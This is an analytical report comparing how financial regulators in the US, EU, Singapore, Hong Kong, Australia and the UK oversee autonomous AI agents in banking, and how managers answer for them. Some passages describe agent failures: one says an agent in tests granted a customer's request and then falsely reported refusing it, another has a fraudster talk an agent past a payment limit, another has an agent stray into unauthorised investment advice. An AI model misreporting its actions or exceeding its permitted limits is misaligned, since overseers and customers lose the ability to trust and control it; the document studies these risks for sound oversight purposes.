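FINRA therefore treats the lack of human approval as a risk to manage and does not prohibit it. Greg Ruppert, the FINRA executive who co-leads its work on generative AI, later described conversational agents as one of six types that brokers were exploring. He points out in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents lack employees' tacit knowledge and may lack the predictability that traditional supervision depends on. The article creates no new requirements.

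Lawyers have drawn stronger conclusions. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* argues that a firm's obligations "shift materially" once its AI can act as well as write. Shumaker's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* advises brokers to have a person validate any customer-facing output and document the sign-off. If a firm applied that advice literally to the overnight agent, someone would have to sign off on every reply in 20,000 conversations. FINRA's text does not go nearly that far, but a cautious compliance officer who reads both documents could easily decide not to deploy the agent.

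The rules on record-keeping are more definite. SEC rules require brokers to keep business communications with customers, including those sent by an AI agent, for at least three years. FINRA also suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. Those records would cover more of the audit trail, but they might still omit a faulty database query made forty steps before the final message. A broker could therefore keep every record the rules clearly require and still be unable to explain what its agent did.

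### From explaining a fund to recommending it

Suppose a US broker instructs its service agent to explain the firm's funds but not to recommend them. A customer asks what the income fund holds, and the agent lists the main holdings. The customer asks which fund pays out the most, and the agent names the income fund. Then the customer says they will retire in the spring with $80,000 in cash and asks what people in that position usually do. The agent replies that many choose the income fund and offers to set up a $40,000 purchase.

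The first two answers are information, but the last is almost certainly a recommendation, because it mentions the customer's situation, a product and an amount. US regulators look at whether a reasonable person would see a communication as a call to action and whether it would influence them to trade a particular security. The more closely a communication fits the customer's circumstances, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

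Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, the broker now needs a reasonable basis to believe the purchase is in this customer's best interest. The agent has two facts about the customer and hasn't collected information about debts, other savings or how soon the customer will need the money. The broker has probably broken the rule, even if the fund does well.

Registration makes this kind of drift less likely among human staff. Employees who do only clerical work don't have to register, but those who recommend securities must pass an exam first. Staff know which group they belong to, so an unqualified employee can say so and transfer the call. Nobody registers an agent, so the broker has to set those limits itself. It could have the agent hand the conversation to a person when a customer describes their own finances, check outgoing replies for anything that sounds like advice, and prevent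 the agent from opening an order in the same conversation.

In *Westpac Securities Administration Ltd v ASIC* (2021), Australia's High Court considered calls in which a bank's staff had encouraged customers to move their retirement savings into its own accounts. The staff had told customers that they were giving only general advice, but the court found that it was personal advice because a reasonable customer would have expected the bank to have considered their circumstances. A similar disclaimer at the start of an AI agent's conversation would probably be no more effective.

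Rule 3110 allows brokers to base their review of correspondence on risk, so a principal need not read every conversation. Suppose the agent holds 2,000 conversations about funds in a week and strays into giving advice in 20 of them. A principal who reads 40 at random has a 67% chance of seeing none of the 20. If all 20 are among 200 conversations in which customers mentioned their own finances, and the principal picks the 40 at random from those, the chance falls to about 1%. Both reviews take the same time, so a broker that knew the second was possible would struggle to defend the first as reasonably designed.

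After finding one such recommendation, the broker has to find out how far the problem extends. National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons* describes this as a duty to understand a material problem's root cause, its extent and any harm to customers. The alert is about employees who misuse AI, but the same steps make sense for an AI agent. They may be easier to carry out, since the broker can search every transcript and replay the same questions.

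FINRA's communications rules fit AI agents less well because they depend on how many people receive a message. If a broker sends the same promotional text to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, a principal generally has to approve it beforehand. Messages to 25 or fewer count as correspondence, which the principal can review afterwards. An agent that writes a fresh reply each time might promote one fund to thousands of customers without sending the same text to more than 25 of them. It seems sensible to treat those replies as one communication, or to let the agent describe funds only in approved wording.

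These rules may change. FINRA is reviewing its rulebook and has considered giving brokers more freedom in how they contact customers. In September 2026 a coalition of state regulators urged FINRA to monitor brokers' use of AI in public communications more closely (Corso, 2026, *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications*).

### US banks: guidance that leaves agents out

Banks have a separate tradition of supervising software, called model risk management, which covers how they test, approve and monitor the models behind decisions such as credit scoring. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their main guidance on it, which dated from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the national bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

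The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Neither part of the overnight agent would therefore be covered, because its language model is generative and the faulty rule about payment dates is an ordinary rule. A credit-scoring model that the agent consulted would still be covered, so the bank would find detailed guidance in this document on testing that model but none on testing the agent that acts on its scores.

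Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators say they won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also promised to ask the industry for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In the meantime, according to a passage quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tools the guidance doesn't cover.

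The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. It calls the technology "super intelligence", which, following an executive order, now covers what the agency used to call artificial intelligence. OCC (2026) advises examiners to focus less on technical sophistication than on the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has transferred to the system and how closely people oversee it. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts documents for staff.

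That fits the overnight case better than the April guidance does, because it no longer matters whether the fault is in a model or a rule. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers of risk. The lowest is for tools under full human control that handle no sensitive data, and the highest is for partly or fully autonomous uses with a high impact on consumers or the bank's finances. Examiners may look harder at agents that make payments or release fraud holds. The tiers carry no fixed controls, so a bank that places its agent in the top tier still has to decide which changes need a person's approval.

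National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) highlights human approval for consequential decisions, records sufficient to reconstruct significant actions, and procedures for suspending a system or reversing harm. These are considerations for examiners, not new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the OCC often writes that a bank "may" or "could" do something.

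Examiners can put pressure on banks without a specific rule, because they can act against any unsafe or unsound practice. In October the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were asking banks how they limit agents, who approves and monitors the agents' actions, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, places these questions mainly in the context of cybersecurity. A bank that had to answer them about its security agents would struggle to justify having no answers about an agent that moves customers' payments.

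### The European Union: high risk for a few uses, disclosure for the rest

The EU's AI Act does not mention agents. It regulates AI systems mostly by what firms use them for, and only a few uses in retail finance count as high-risk. These include evaluating a person's creditworthiness and, in life and health insurance, assessing risk and setting prices for individuals. Motor and home insurance aren't on the high-risk list, and the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

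Most of the overnight agent's work is therefore not high-risk. When it answers questions, freezes cards or moves payment dates, the main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This duty does not depend on how much harm a mistake could cause, so it is the same for an agent that can move a customer's savings as for one that only gives out opening hours.

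An agent can move into high-risk use during a conversation, much as it can move from giving information to giving advice. If a customer asks for a higher credit limit and the agent passes the request to a scoring system, the scoring system is high-risk, and the agent may only be doing preparatory work. If the agent itself reads six months of spending and turns the customer down, it is assessing creditworthiness. The Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, but not when the system profiles people.

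The high-risk list also includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which can include a person's voice. A voice agent that detects anger in a caller's tone may therefore fall under the strict rules, while software that detects anger in typed words does not. A bank that analyses callers' voices to alert staff to distress could face heavier duties than if it ignored how callers sound.

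For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override or disregard its output, and stop it safely. This doesn't amount to approving each decision. The only systems for which the Act requires two people to confirm a result separately are those that identify people remotely from biometric data, and even that rule has exceptions. A lender could probably comply with a person on the loop, provided that person has the competence, training and authority that the Act also requires. (Data protection law separately gives people some rights to human involvement in automated decisions.)

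The firm must keep the logs a high-risk system automatically generates, if it controls them, for at least six months. Banking law often requires lenders to keep records for longer, so a lender might still have the logs when a customer asks about a loan it refused seven months earlier.

The duty to tell customers they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start the same day, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and insurance.

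The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is more useful for a bank that buys its agent from a vendor. The bank remains fully responsible for complying with financial law when it outsources technology. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, assess suppliers before signing, and report major incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its regulator rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank must have a tested plan for leaving the supplier.

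DORA gives the bank a way to demand evidence that an outside company holds. It also requires the bank to plan for a supplier withdrawing its model. But DORA is about whether technology is secure and available. If an agent ran all night without interruption but set wrong payment dates, the bank might not see the errors as a technology incident.

### Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia

Singapore has gone furthest in writing general expectations for AI in finance. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines that covered "newer developments such as AI agents" (*Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, 2025). The final guidelines, published on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions. They still cover agents, according to Digital Policy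 Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when assessing its risk. Under the central statement on responsibility, institutions "remain accountable for AI used in the services they deliver", including AI from third parties (quoted in *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, The Straits Times, 2026). Each firm needs an inventory of its AI that records details such as approved uses and who is accountable. Its risk assessments must consider how autonomous a system is and what could happen if it performs badly. Uses with a high impact on customers, such as credit decisions, need stricter controls.

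Firms should have their governance, inventories and risk assessments ready by 7 October 2027, and their controls on testing, monitoring and human oversight by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). In the year between, a bank could meet the guidelines by having recorded and assessed its overnight agent, without yet meeting the expectations on how to oversee it. If a firm can't bring a vendor's AI within its risk appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing it.

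MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need. In July 2026 it published a white paper with banks and technology firms on controlling agents while they run. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry-developed framework. MAS has since released open-source software that implements the framework, for firms to experiment with. Its managing director told a conference in October that firms "must be able to ensure" that agents stay within users' instructions, company policy and risk limits, according to Tan's *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026).

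Hong Kong has been more explicit about human involvement. In an August 2024 circular on generative AI and consumer protection, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) expects banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of customer-facing deployments, to ensure the output is accurate and not misleading. The board and senior management remain accountable for decisions the AI makes. The HKMA's 2019 principles also call for audit logs that allow a bank to investigate an AI system's results.

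The circular does not define when the early stage ends. This may have been practical in 2024, when most systems only answered questions, but it is awkward for agents, which gain new tools and powers over time. A bank could reasonably treat each new power, such as moving payments, as the start of another early stage. The HKMA has published more since. In a headline alongside *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, Risk.net described the Hong Kong approach as supportive of agentic AI and noted that smaller banks could find model governance difficult.

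Australia relies mainly on existing law. A financial services licence requires a firm to provide its services efficiently, honestly and fairly, and to ensure that its representatives are trained and competent. Representatives are people or companies, so the training duty does not cover software, the same gap as in US registration. The broader duty does apply to an agent's conduct, because the licensee is still providing the service. In 2016 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) addressed a similar problem in its guidance on automated investment advice. ASIC expects a firm to test and monitor the advice and to have people who understand the algorithm, so the competence test applies to the people in charge of the automated adviser.

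ASIC found weak governance when it reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 firms in 2024. Nearly half the firms had no policies that considered consumer fairness or bias. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees the safety of banks and insurers, has a binding standard on operational risk, CPS 230, in force since July 2025. The standard makes the board accountable for that risk and requires firms to manage their important suppliers, whatever technology is involved. Like DORA, it is stronger on keeping services running than on whether a service treated a particular customer correctly.

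### Whether neutral rules are enough

Supporters of technology-neutral rules argue that the duty belongs to the firm, whatever does the work. "The supervisory requirements and obligations of firms don't change because of AI," FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a Bloomberg conference in New York. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* also reports that Randich thinks accountable people will matter even more as firms adopt agents. FINRA's predecessor took the same approach in 2001, when it applied the existing suitability rule to examples of online tools to explain when a broker's website was making a recommendation.

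With neutral rules, regulators also don't have to define an agent. Firms already use the word for systems that only answer questions, and they would probably stop using it if agents faced heavier duties. A definition could also leave out the OCC's rules-based agent that starts transactions. A detailed rule could soon be out of date, and American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* interprets the decision to leave agents out of the April guidance as a way to avoid that. On that reading, banks still have to govern their agents under their existing risk management.

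The opposing view is that this leaves firms to guess. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that bankers must sort out the concerns about agentic AI themselves. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal agencies spent the year putting agents outside their guidance, and that state attorneys general have asked Congress to do the opposite. Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, has asked why anyone would give an agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*).

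Menon's comparison shows where neutral rules are weak. A portfolio manager has passed exams, has a named supervisor and can lose the right to work in the industry. If a firm replaces that person with an agent under unchanged rules, it still has a duty to supervise, but those safeguards disappear and the rules don't replace them. The firm can then have fewer specific obligations for the agent than it had for the employee.

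But this doesn't require a separate code for agents. Regulators could keep the general duty and rewrite the parts that assume the worker is human. In place of an exam, they could require a firm to test an agent before it takes on a regulated task and again after every significant change. They could specify when checks by an AI monitor count as review and which intermediate steps the firm must record. They could also base the list of actions that need a person's approval on how those actions affect the customer, so that the list would apply to any software, whether or not it was an agent.

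A regulator can use neutral rules to punish a firm after a failure more easily than the firm can use them to work out beforehand how much supervision is enough. After the overnight fault, a regulator in any of these places could find a general duty that the bank had arguably breached. But the afternoon before, the bank could have read almost any of the texts without learning whether someone had to approve a change of payment date. The HKMA's circular comes closest to settling this, and only for a system in its early stage.

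The table compares the main texts. It leaves out the UK, which relies heavily on the personal responsibility of senior managers.

| Jurisdiction and text | Binding? | Names agents? | Requires human approval? | Evidence a firm must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US brokers: FINRA and SEC rules | Yes | No, though FINRA's 2026 report discusses them | For some promotional texts, but not for each action | Customer communications for at least three years, and written proof of reviews |
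| US banks: model-risk guidance, April 2026 | No | Only to exclude them | No | None for agents |
| US national banks: OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | No | Yes | No, but examiners may consider it for consequential decisions | None required; examiners may look for records that reconstruct significant actions |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Yes | No | No, but people must be able to override and stop the system | Automatic logs for at least six months |
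| EU: AI Act, other customer-facing uses | Yes | No | No; customers must know they are dealing with an AI | No specific logs |
| EU: DORA | Yes | No | No | A register of technology contracts and records of incidents |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines, from October 2027 | No, but they affect MAS's view of a firm | Yes | Human oversight in proportion to risk | An inventory of AI uses and the people accountable, with risk assessments |
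| Hong Kong: HKMA circular of 2024 and principles of 2019 | Supervisory guidance | No; the circular covers generative AI | A human in the loop in the early stage of customer-facing use | Audit logs and documentation |
| Australia: licence duties and CPS 230 | Yes | No | No | Records showing compliance, and a register of important suppliers |

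## Personal accountability: can a named manager answer for actions nobody watched?

In the UK, the FCA could ask the overnight bank which senior manager was responsible for its agent, and the bank would have to name one. That manager was probably asleep while the agent set 100 wrong payment dates. They had approved none of the changes and may never have heard of the faulty rule.

Whether it is fair to make a manager answer for what an unsupervised agent did overnight depends on what answering involves. Liability falls on the bank, which has to put the accounts right even if none of its staff did anything wrong. Personal accountability means the regulator can fine the manager or ban them from the industry. Blame is the judgement that someone behaved badly and deserves criticism. The duty to explain means having to tell customers, the board or the regulator what happened and why.

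A person or firm can have one of these without the others. The bank might compensate all 100 customers even though nobody deserves blame. The employee who carelessly loaded the update may deserve serious blame but face no action from the FCA. The senior manager may owe the board an explanation and be able to give a good one.

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) similarly distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Active responsibility is people's sense beforehand that preventing harm is their job. They warn that a remedy for one gap may leave the others open. For example, a compensation fund would pay the bank's customers without explaining anything to them.

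### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, considered machines that learn while in use, so that their makers and operators can no longer predict what they will do. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for its behaviour. Applied to the overnight agent, the argument runs:

1. A person can fairly answer for an outcome only if they could have known of it and prevented it.
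2. Nobody at the bank could have known of, or prevented, any individual action the agent took overnight.
3. So nobody at the bank can fairly answer for those actions.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and both sound reasonable. It seems harsh to hold people accountable for things they could not have known about, and no one can follow ten account changes a minute.

The problem with the second premise is the word "individual". Anyone running such a service could have known that untested rule changes sometimes produce wrong dates, and the bank could have tested this one, even though nobody could have known that at 01:40 the agent would move a particular customer's payment to the wrong day. Similarly, the head of a contact centre with 250 handlers never knew what each of them said on a given call, but still answered for the training, scripts, sales targets and checks, which a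 person in that job could change.

The first premise is plausible if "answer for" means "take the blame for", but much less so if it means "explain". A ship's captain has to explain a grounding that happened while they were asleep, and an editor has to explain a libel they never read. Asking either of them for an explanation is fair, even if punishing them might not be.

Those who see an accountability gap can reasonably reply that a manager can limit a class of actions only if someone has thought of that class. Banks have learned over decades that human handlers rush, forget, or chase bonuses. The list of ways agents go wrong is newer and changes with each model. In tests against banking conduct rules, an agent granted a customer's late request and then said it had refused, which few people would have thought to test for. Managing by class also requires evidence. The law firm RPC notes in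 *AI in financial services* that when a firm can't explain its AI's results, its senior managers have difficulty proving that they understood and controlled it.

So there is a gap, but it is smaller than the argument suggests. It covers only failures that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, at a bank that had taken sensible precautions. The faulty update falls outside it, because that was an ordinary mistake which an ordinary test would probably have caught.

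Even in such cases, somebody chose to give the agent its powers, and a manager who knew that people understood a new model poorly could have given it fewer. If this argument is taken too far, managers would be to blame for anything that follows from using AI at all. Employers would likewise be to blame for every bad recruit, since they know that some will turn out badly in ways no interview could reveal. The argument works better as a reason to extend an agent's powers gradually.

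### Answering without being at fault

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to close the remaining gap by separating answerability from blame. On their account, people oversee an agent mostly before and after it acts. Beforehand, a person sets its purposes and limits, what it should weigh, and when it must call for help. Afterwards, the person reads what it did and revises those instructions. Whoever takes on this role must answer for any harm the role required them to guard against, even if they did everything right. Baum, Kiener and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, after strict offences in law, which require neither intention nor negligence.

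The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to respond to, which rules out unforeseeable harms. Baum and colleagues answer this objection by distinguishing two kinds of opportunity. The manager had no chance to notice a wrong date at 01:40, but had months to take precautions against wrong dates in general, and taking precautions is itself a response to the reasons for avoiding the harm.

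The manager's answer may be a justification, which shows that the arrangements were sound and the harm happened anyway, or an excuse, which admits that the arrangements were inadequate but shows that the manager could not reasonably have known. The question of blame arises only if the manager has neither. The people affected are entitled to ask for an answer even if the bank cannot reconstruct what its agent did.

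This seems right about the duty to explain, and it refutes the first premise for that duty. But the duty is also easy for the manager to meet. Someone who must explain every harm, and can do so with a well-written document, may put the effort into the document rather than into overseeing the agent. Baum and colleagues call this risk "oversight theatre" and say that if an agent can't be genuinely overseen, the person responsible should postpone using it.

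Their account covers one person who oversees one or more agents, and they leave institutions for later work. In a bank, different people write the rules, approve the limits, buy the model and staff the night shift, and each can truthfully say that the others had a part in what an agent did. UK law deals with this by requiring the bank to assign responsibilities to named people in advance.

### The Senior Managers Regime and reasonable steps

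After the financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that senior bankers had known "they would not be punished for what they could not see", and that executives hid behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime was designed to end both excuses. It has applied to banks since 2016, to insurers since 2018 and to most other financial firms since 2019.

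Each firm allocates its activities to senior managers, whom the regulator must approve. A document called a Statement of Responsibilities sets out what each of them answers for. The regulator can act against a senior manager who personally breaks a conduct rule. It can also act when the firm breaks a rule, but then it has to show that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the part of the business where that happened; and
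- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

A manager can take "reasonable steps" without checking every action. Whether the steps were reasonable depends on what the manager knew or should have known, how they organised the work, and what they did about warnings. One conduct rule requires managers to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee their work. An agent isn't a person, so in the regime's terms the head of customer operations delegates to whoever runs the agent and must supervise that person.

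The 100 wrong dates would not by themselves make anyone personally liable. The FCA would first have to show that the bank broke a rule, perhaps by letting untested updates go live. Then it would look at what the manager should have done. The manager would have a good defence if they had required a second employee to test each update and could show that staff normally did so, even if somebody skipped the test that evening. They would not have a good defence if they had never asked how updates went live.

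Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped that requirement in 2016, and the regulator now has to prove that they did not. A manager could therefore, in theory, benefit from poor records. But running an agent with no usable audit trail would itself give the FCA evidence that the manager had failed to keep control of the business, which includes being able to find out what it did.

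The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that several managers can end up answering for the same AI tool. For the overnight agent, they might be the heads of operations and technology. The regime can cope with this if the managers agreed beforehand who would decide what. Otherwise, they can again use the old excuse that the decision was collective.

A bill before Parliament in 2026 would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from statute. The bill was in the House of Lords in July, and Simmons & Simmons expected it to become law by the end of the year (*SMCR+ View*, 2026).

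### What the Mills Review found

Mills found that the regime works at levels 1 to 3 of his five levels of autonomy, where a person still does the work or makes the decision. At level 3, though, people may have to challenge the AI's recommendations properly. At level 4, where the AI prepares an action and a person authorises it, accountability remains clear but oversight becomes harder. At level 5, where the overnight agent operates, he thinks accountability is still clear but "harder to exercise", and he expects firms to struggle to show that humans have meaningful control.

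Accountability is clear in that a document still names someone, but it is harder to exercise because that person may be unable to influence the agent's behaviour or explain it afterwards. Mills also warns of a possible gap at levels 4 and 5, where the regulator might be unable to identify who was responsible in practice. That warning is consistent with his claim of clarity only if the person named in the document and the person with real influence can be different people, as they easily can be in a large bank.

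He thinks two developments might help. New kinds of model may be less opaque, and better assurance tools could test an agent before launch and during use, including when another company supplies the model. These improvements may arrive by 2030, but a manager signing off an agent now can't rely on them.

No firm that responded to Mills wanted to change the accountability model. What firms wanted was clearer guidance on reasonable steps, which Mills agrees could give them more confidence to adopt autonomous AI. His third recommendation to the FCA is to monitor the move towards autonomy and adapt the regulatory frameworks as it happens. It has five actions:

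1. Track how far firms have moved towards levels 4 and 5, and where that makes accountability a more serious concern.
2. Clarify how the Senior Managers Regime, the Consumer Duty and governance rules apply, including how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps.
3. Strengthen expectations about evidence, with tests that continue after launch and controls that detect an agent moving outside its expected bounds.
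4. Use what the FCA learns from supervising firms to decide when to interpret the frameworks more explicitly or change them.
5. Make the FCA's own policy and rule-making respond faster.

The second action would most help the manager of the overnight agent, but Mills asks the FCA to provide the clarification instead of offering it himself. He doesn't say, for example, whether a manager should insist on testing every update or only major ones.

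The FCA may have a little time, because most agents still seem to be at the levels where Mills thinks the regime works. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

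### The Treasury Committee and the FCA

The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for the same clarification on 20 January 2026, six months before Mills reported. It accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. Sagar (2026) reports in *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks* that the committee found the FCA reactive and thought it had given firms little practical clarity.

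According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. The guidance would cover consumer protection and explain the accountability and "level of assurance" expected from senior managers when AI causes harm. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) described the request more simply, as a question of how much managers need to understand the systems they oversee. For a head of operations, that could mean knowing how a language model works, or only what the firm's model is allowed to do and how often it gets things wrong.

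Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* reports that the FCA had argued its rulebook was already flexible enough to cover AI. In responses that Parliament published in April, all three bodies rejected the "wait and see" description and said that existing frameworks applied (Financial Institutions News, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, later said that relying on principles had been "critical" to keeping pace with change (International Adviser, *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*). An FCA blog post in June said that "we are not going to introduce new regulations for AI" (quoted by FOW, 2026). In October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee that the FCA wasn't seeking new powers over AI.

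Some firms and advisers have complained that holding managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand is unduly burdensome. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding from them, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). That reply is fair as far as it goes. Nobody expects the head of a bank's mortgage business to be able to derive its credit model, but they should know which kinds of applicants it tends to assess wrongly.

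The FCA and the committee were partly arguing about different things, because the FCA argued against new rules while the committee had asked for guidance on existing ones. In March 2026 the FCA accepted part of that request and promised to publish examples of good and poor practice.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, has 20 short case studies. It creates no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) points out. The good practices include clearly defined triggers for involving a person, and senior managers who oversee and challenge how the firm handles AI risks. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* adds that managers should seek information and expertise where they need it, and that human oversight should be more than a box-ticking exercise.

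In the examples of poor practice, some firms launched AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and the governance these firms added later left gaps in accountability. Other firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). By contrast, one firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before launch.

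Lawyers disagree about how useful the FCA's findings are. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) draws a practical test from them: whether the firm can say who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, thinks the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. Before they came out, Ropes & Gray (2026) predicted that even non-binding examples would shape supervisors' questions.

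They are probably both right. A manager who has read the examples knows that the overnight agent needs triggers, monitoring and a route for raising concerns, but still doesn't know whether one reviewer is enough for 20,000 conversations. The committee asked what level of assurance the FCA expects, and the examples do not specify one. A later version might, since the FCA's data chief, Rusu (2026), said in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* that the regulator would update the examples as the technology evolves. The FCA also says it is implementing six of Mills's seven recommendations, including the third.

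### Three cases

Specific failures make it easier to judge what counts as reasonable. In each case below, the agent works overnight and the manager learns of the failure in the morning. The table lists what the manager would want to be able to show the FCA.

| What happened | Evidence the manager would need |
|---|---|
| The agent broke one of its limits | The written limit and who approved it; how the payments system enforced it; results of tests in which staff tried to talk the agent past it; the log of the action; who received an alert, and when |
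| The agent kept to its limits and still harmed customers | Who wrote, tested and approved the update; the test results; why the bank set the limits where it did; the error and complaint figures the manager saw, and what they did about them; what the night reviewer had authority to stop |
| The vendor changed the model at 02:00 | Contract terms on notice and fixed versions; the version that handled each conversation; results of the bank's own tests before and after the change; the fallback plan and its last rehearsal; the bank's dealings with the vendor |

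In the first case, the bank requires a person to handle any payment to a new recipient. A fraudster who has got into a customer's account tells the agent that an existing recipient has changed banks, and the agent sends £4,000 at 01:15.

Although the agent did exactly what the bank had forbidden, the manager's position depends on how the bank enforced the limit. If a human handler had made the payment, the manager could point to the rule, the training and the handler's signature. But if the limit existed only in the agent's instructions, the manager was relying on a language model to resist persuasion, and these models are known to fail at this sometimes. A claim that nobody could have foreseen the payment would be weak. If the payments system should have blocked the new recipient and a software defect let the payment through, the manager is in a much better position, provided somebody had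 tested the block.

Under UK regulation, the bank remains responsible for the payment because it decided what the agent could access and which controls to apply, even if it can later recover money from the agent's provider. Baum and colleagues would instead hold the provider answerable when an agent fails to follow instructions that its overseer set carefully.

The faulty update belongs to the second case, since all 100 wrong changes were within the agent's limits. Two banks could have the same fault, where one manager had arranged for a colleague to try each update on 100 past requests and the other bank did no testing. Even at the first bank, there is a 13% chance that the test finds nothing and the update goes live.

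If the first bank is unlucky, its customers suffer as much as the second bank's. Both banks are liable, and both managers owe an explanation. But the first manager can produce the test results and justify what was done, while the second has no justification and little excuse. The regime should treat the managers differently, and it can, because it focuses on the steps they took. The risk is hindsight, since after any failure it is easy to say that 200 requests would have been more reasonable.

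Harm within the limits is harder to judge when nothing is faulty. When the customer moved £1,000 out of savings every night for two weeks and gambled it away, the agent followed its instructions. The manager would have to show that the bank had considered such customers when it set the limits. In one of the FCA's examples of good practice, a firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need help from a person.

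In the third case, the vendor replaces the model behind the agent at 02:00. The new version is better at most things but passes fewer customers to staff. Suppose one conversation in 100 involves serious money trouble, and the old version passed 95% of those customers to staff while the new one passes 60%. Between 02:00 and 06:00 the agent handles 10,000 conversations, about 100 of them with such customers, and about 35 people whom the old version would have passed to staff don't reach them.

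Nobody at the bank chose this change or knew about it, but whether that leaves a true responsibility gap depends largely on how the bank had set up its connection to the vendor. Vendors often let a customer either stay on a fixed model version or follow the newest one automatically. If the bank had chosen to follow the newest, only the timing of the change was a surprise. If the vendor altered a version it had promised to keep fixed, the manager has a far better excuse. Either way, the FCA's examples of good practice include planning for vendors' model updates, so a manager could hardly claim never to have considered the possibility.

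The bank could also have detected the change itself by running 20 test conversations every half hour with invented customers in money trouble, and raising an alarm if the agent handed over fewer than 17 to staff. The old version would hand over 19 on average and the new one 12. Each run would have a 98% chance of detecting the new version and less than a 2% chance of a false alarm. Over 16 runs a night, there would still be a false alarm on more than one night in five, but these almost disappear if the software repeats a failed test before it alerts anyone. An alarm at 02:30 that sent the agent back to the old version, or put staff on those conversations, would have left about four customers without help instead of 35.

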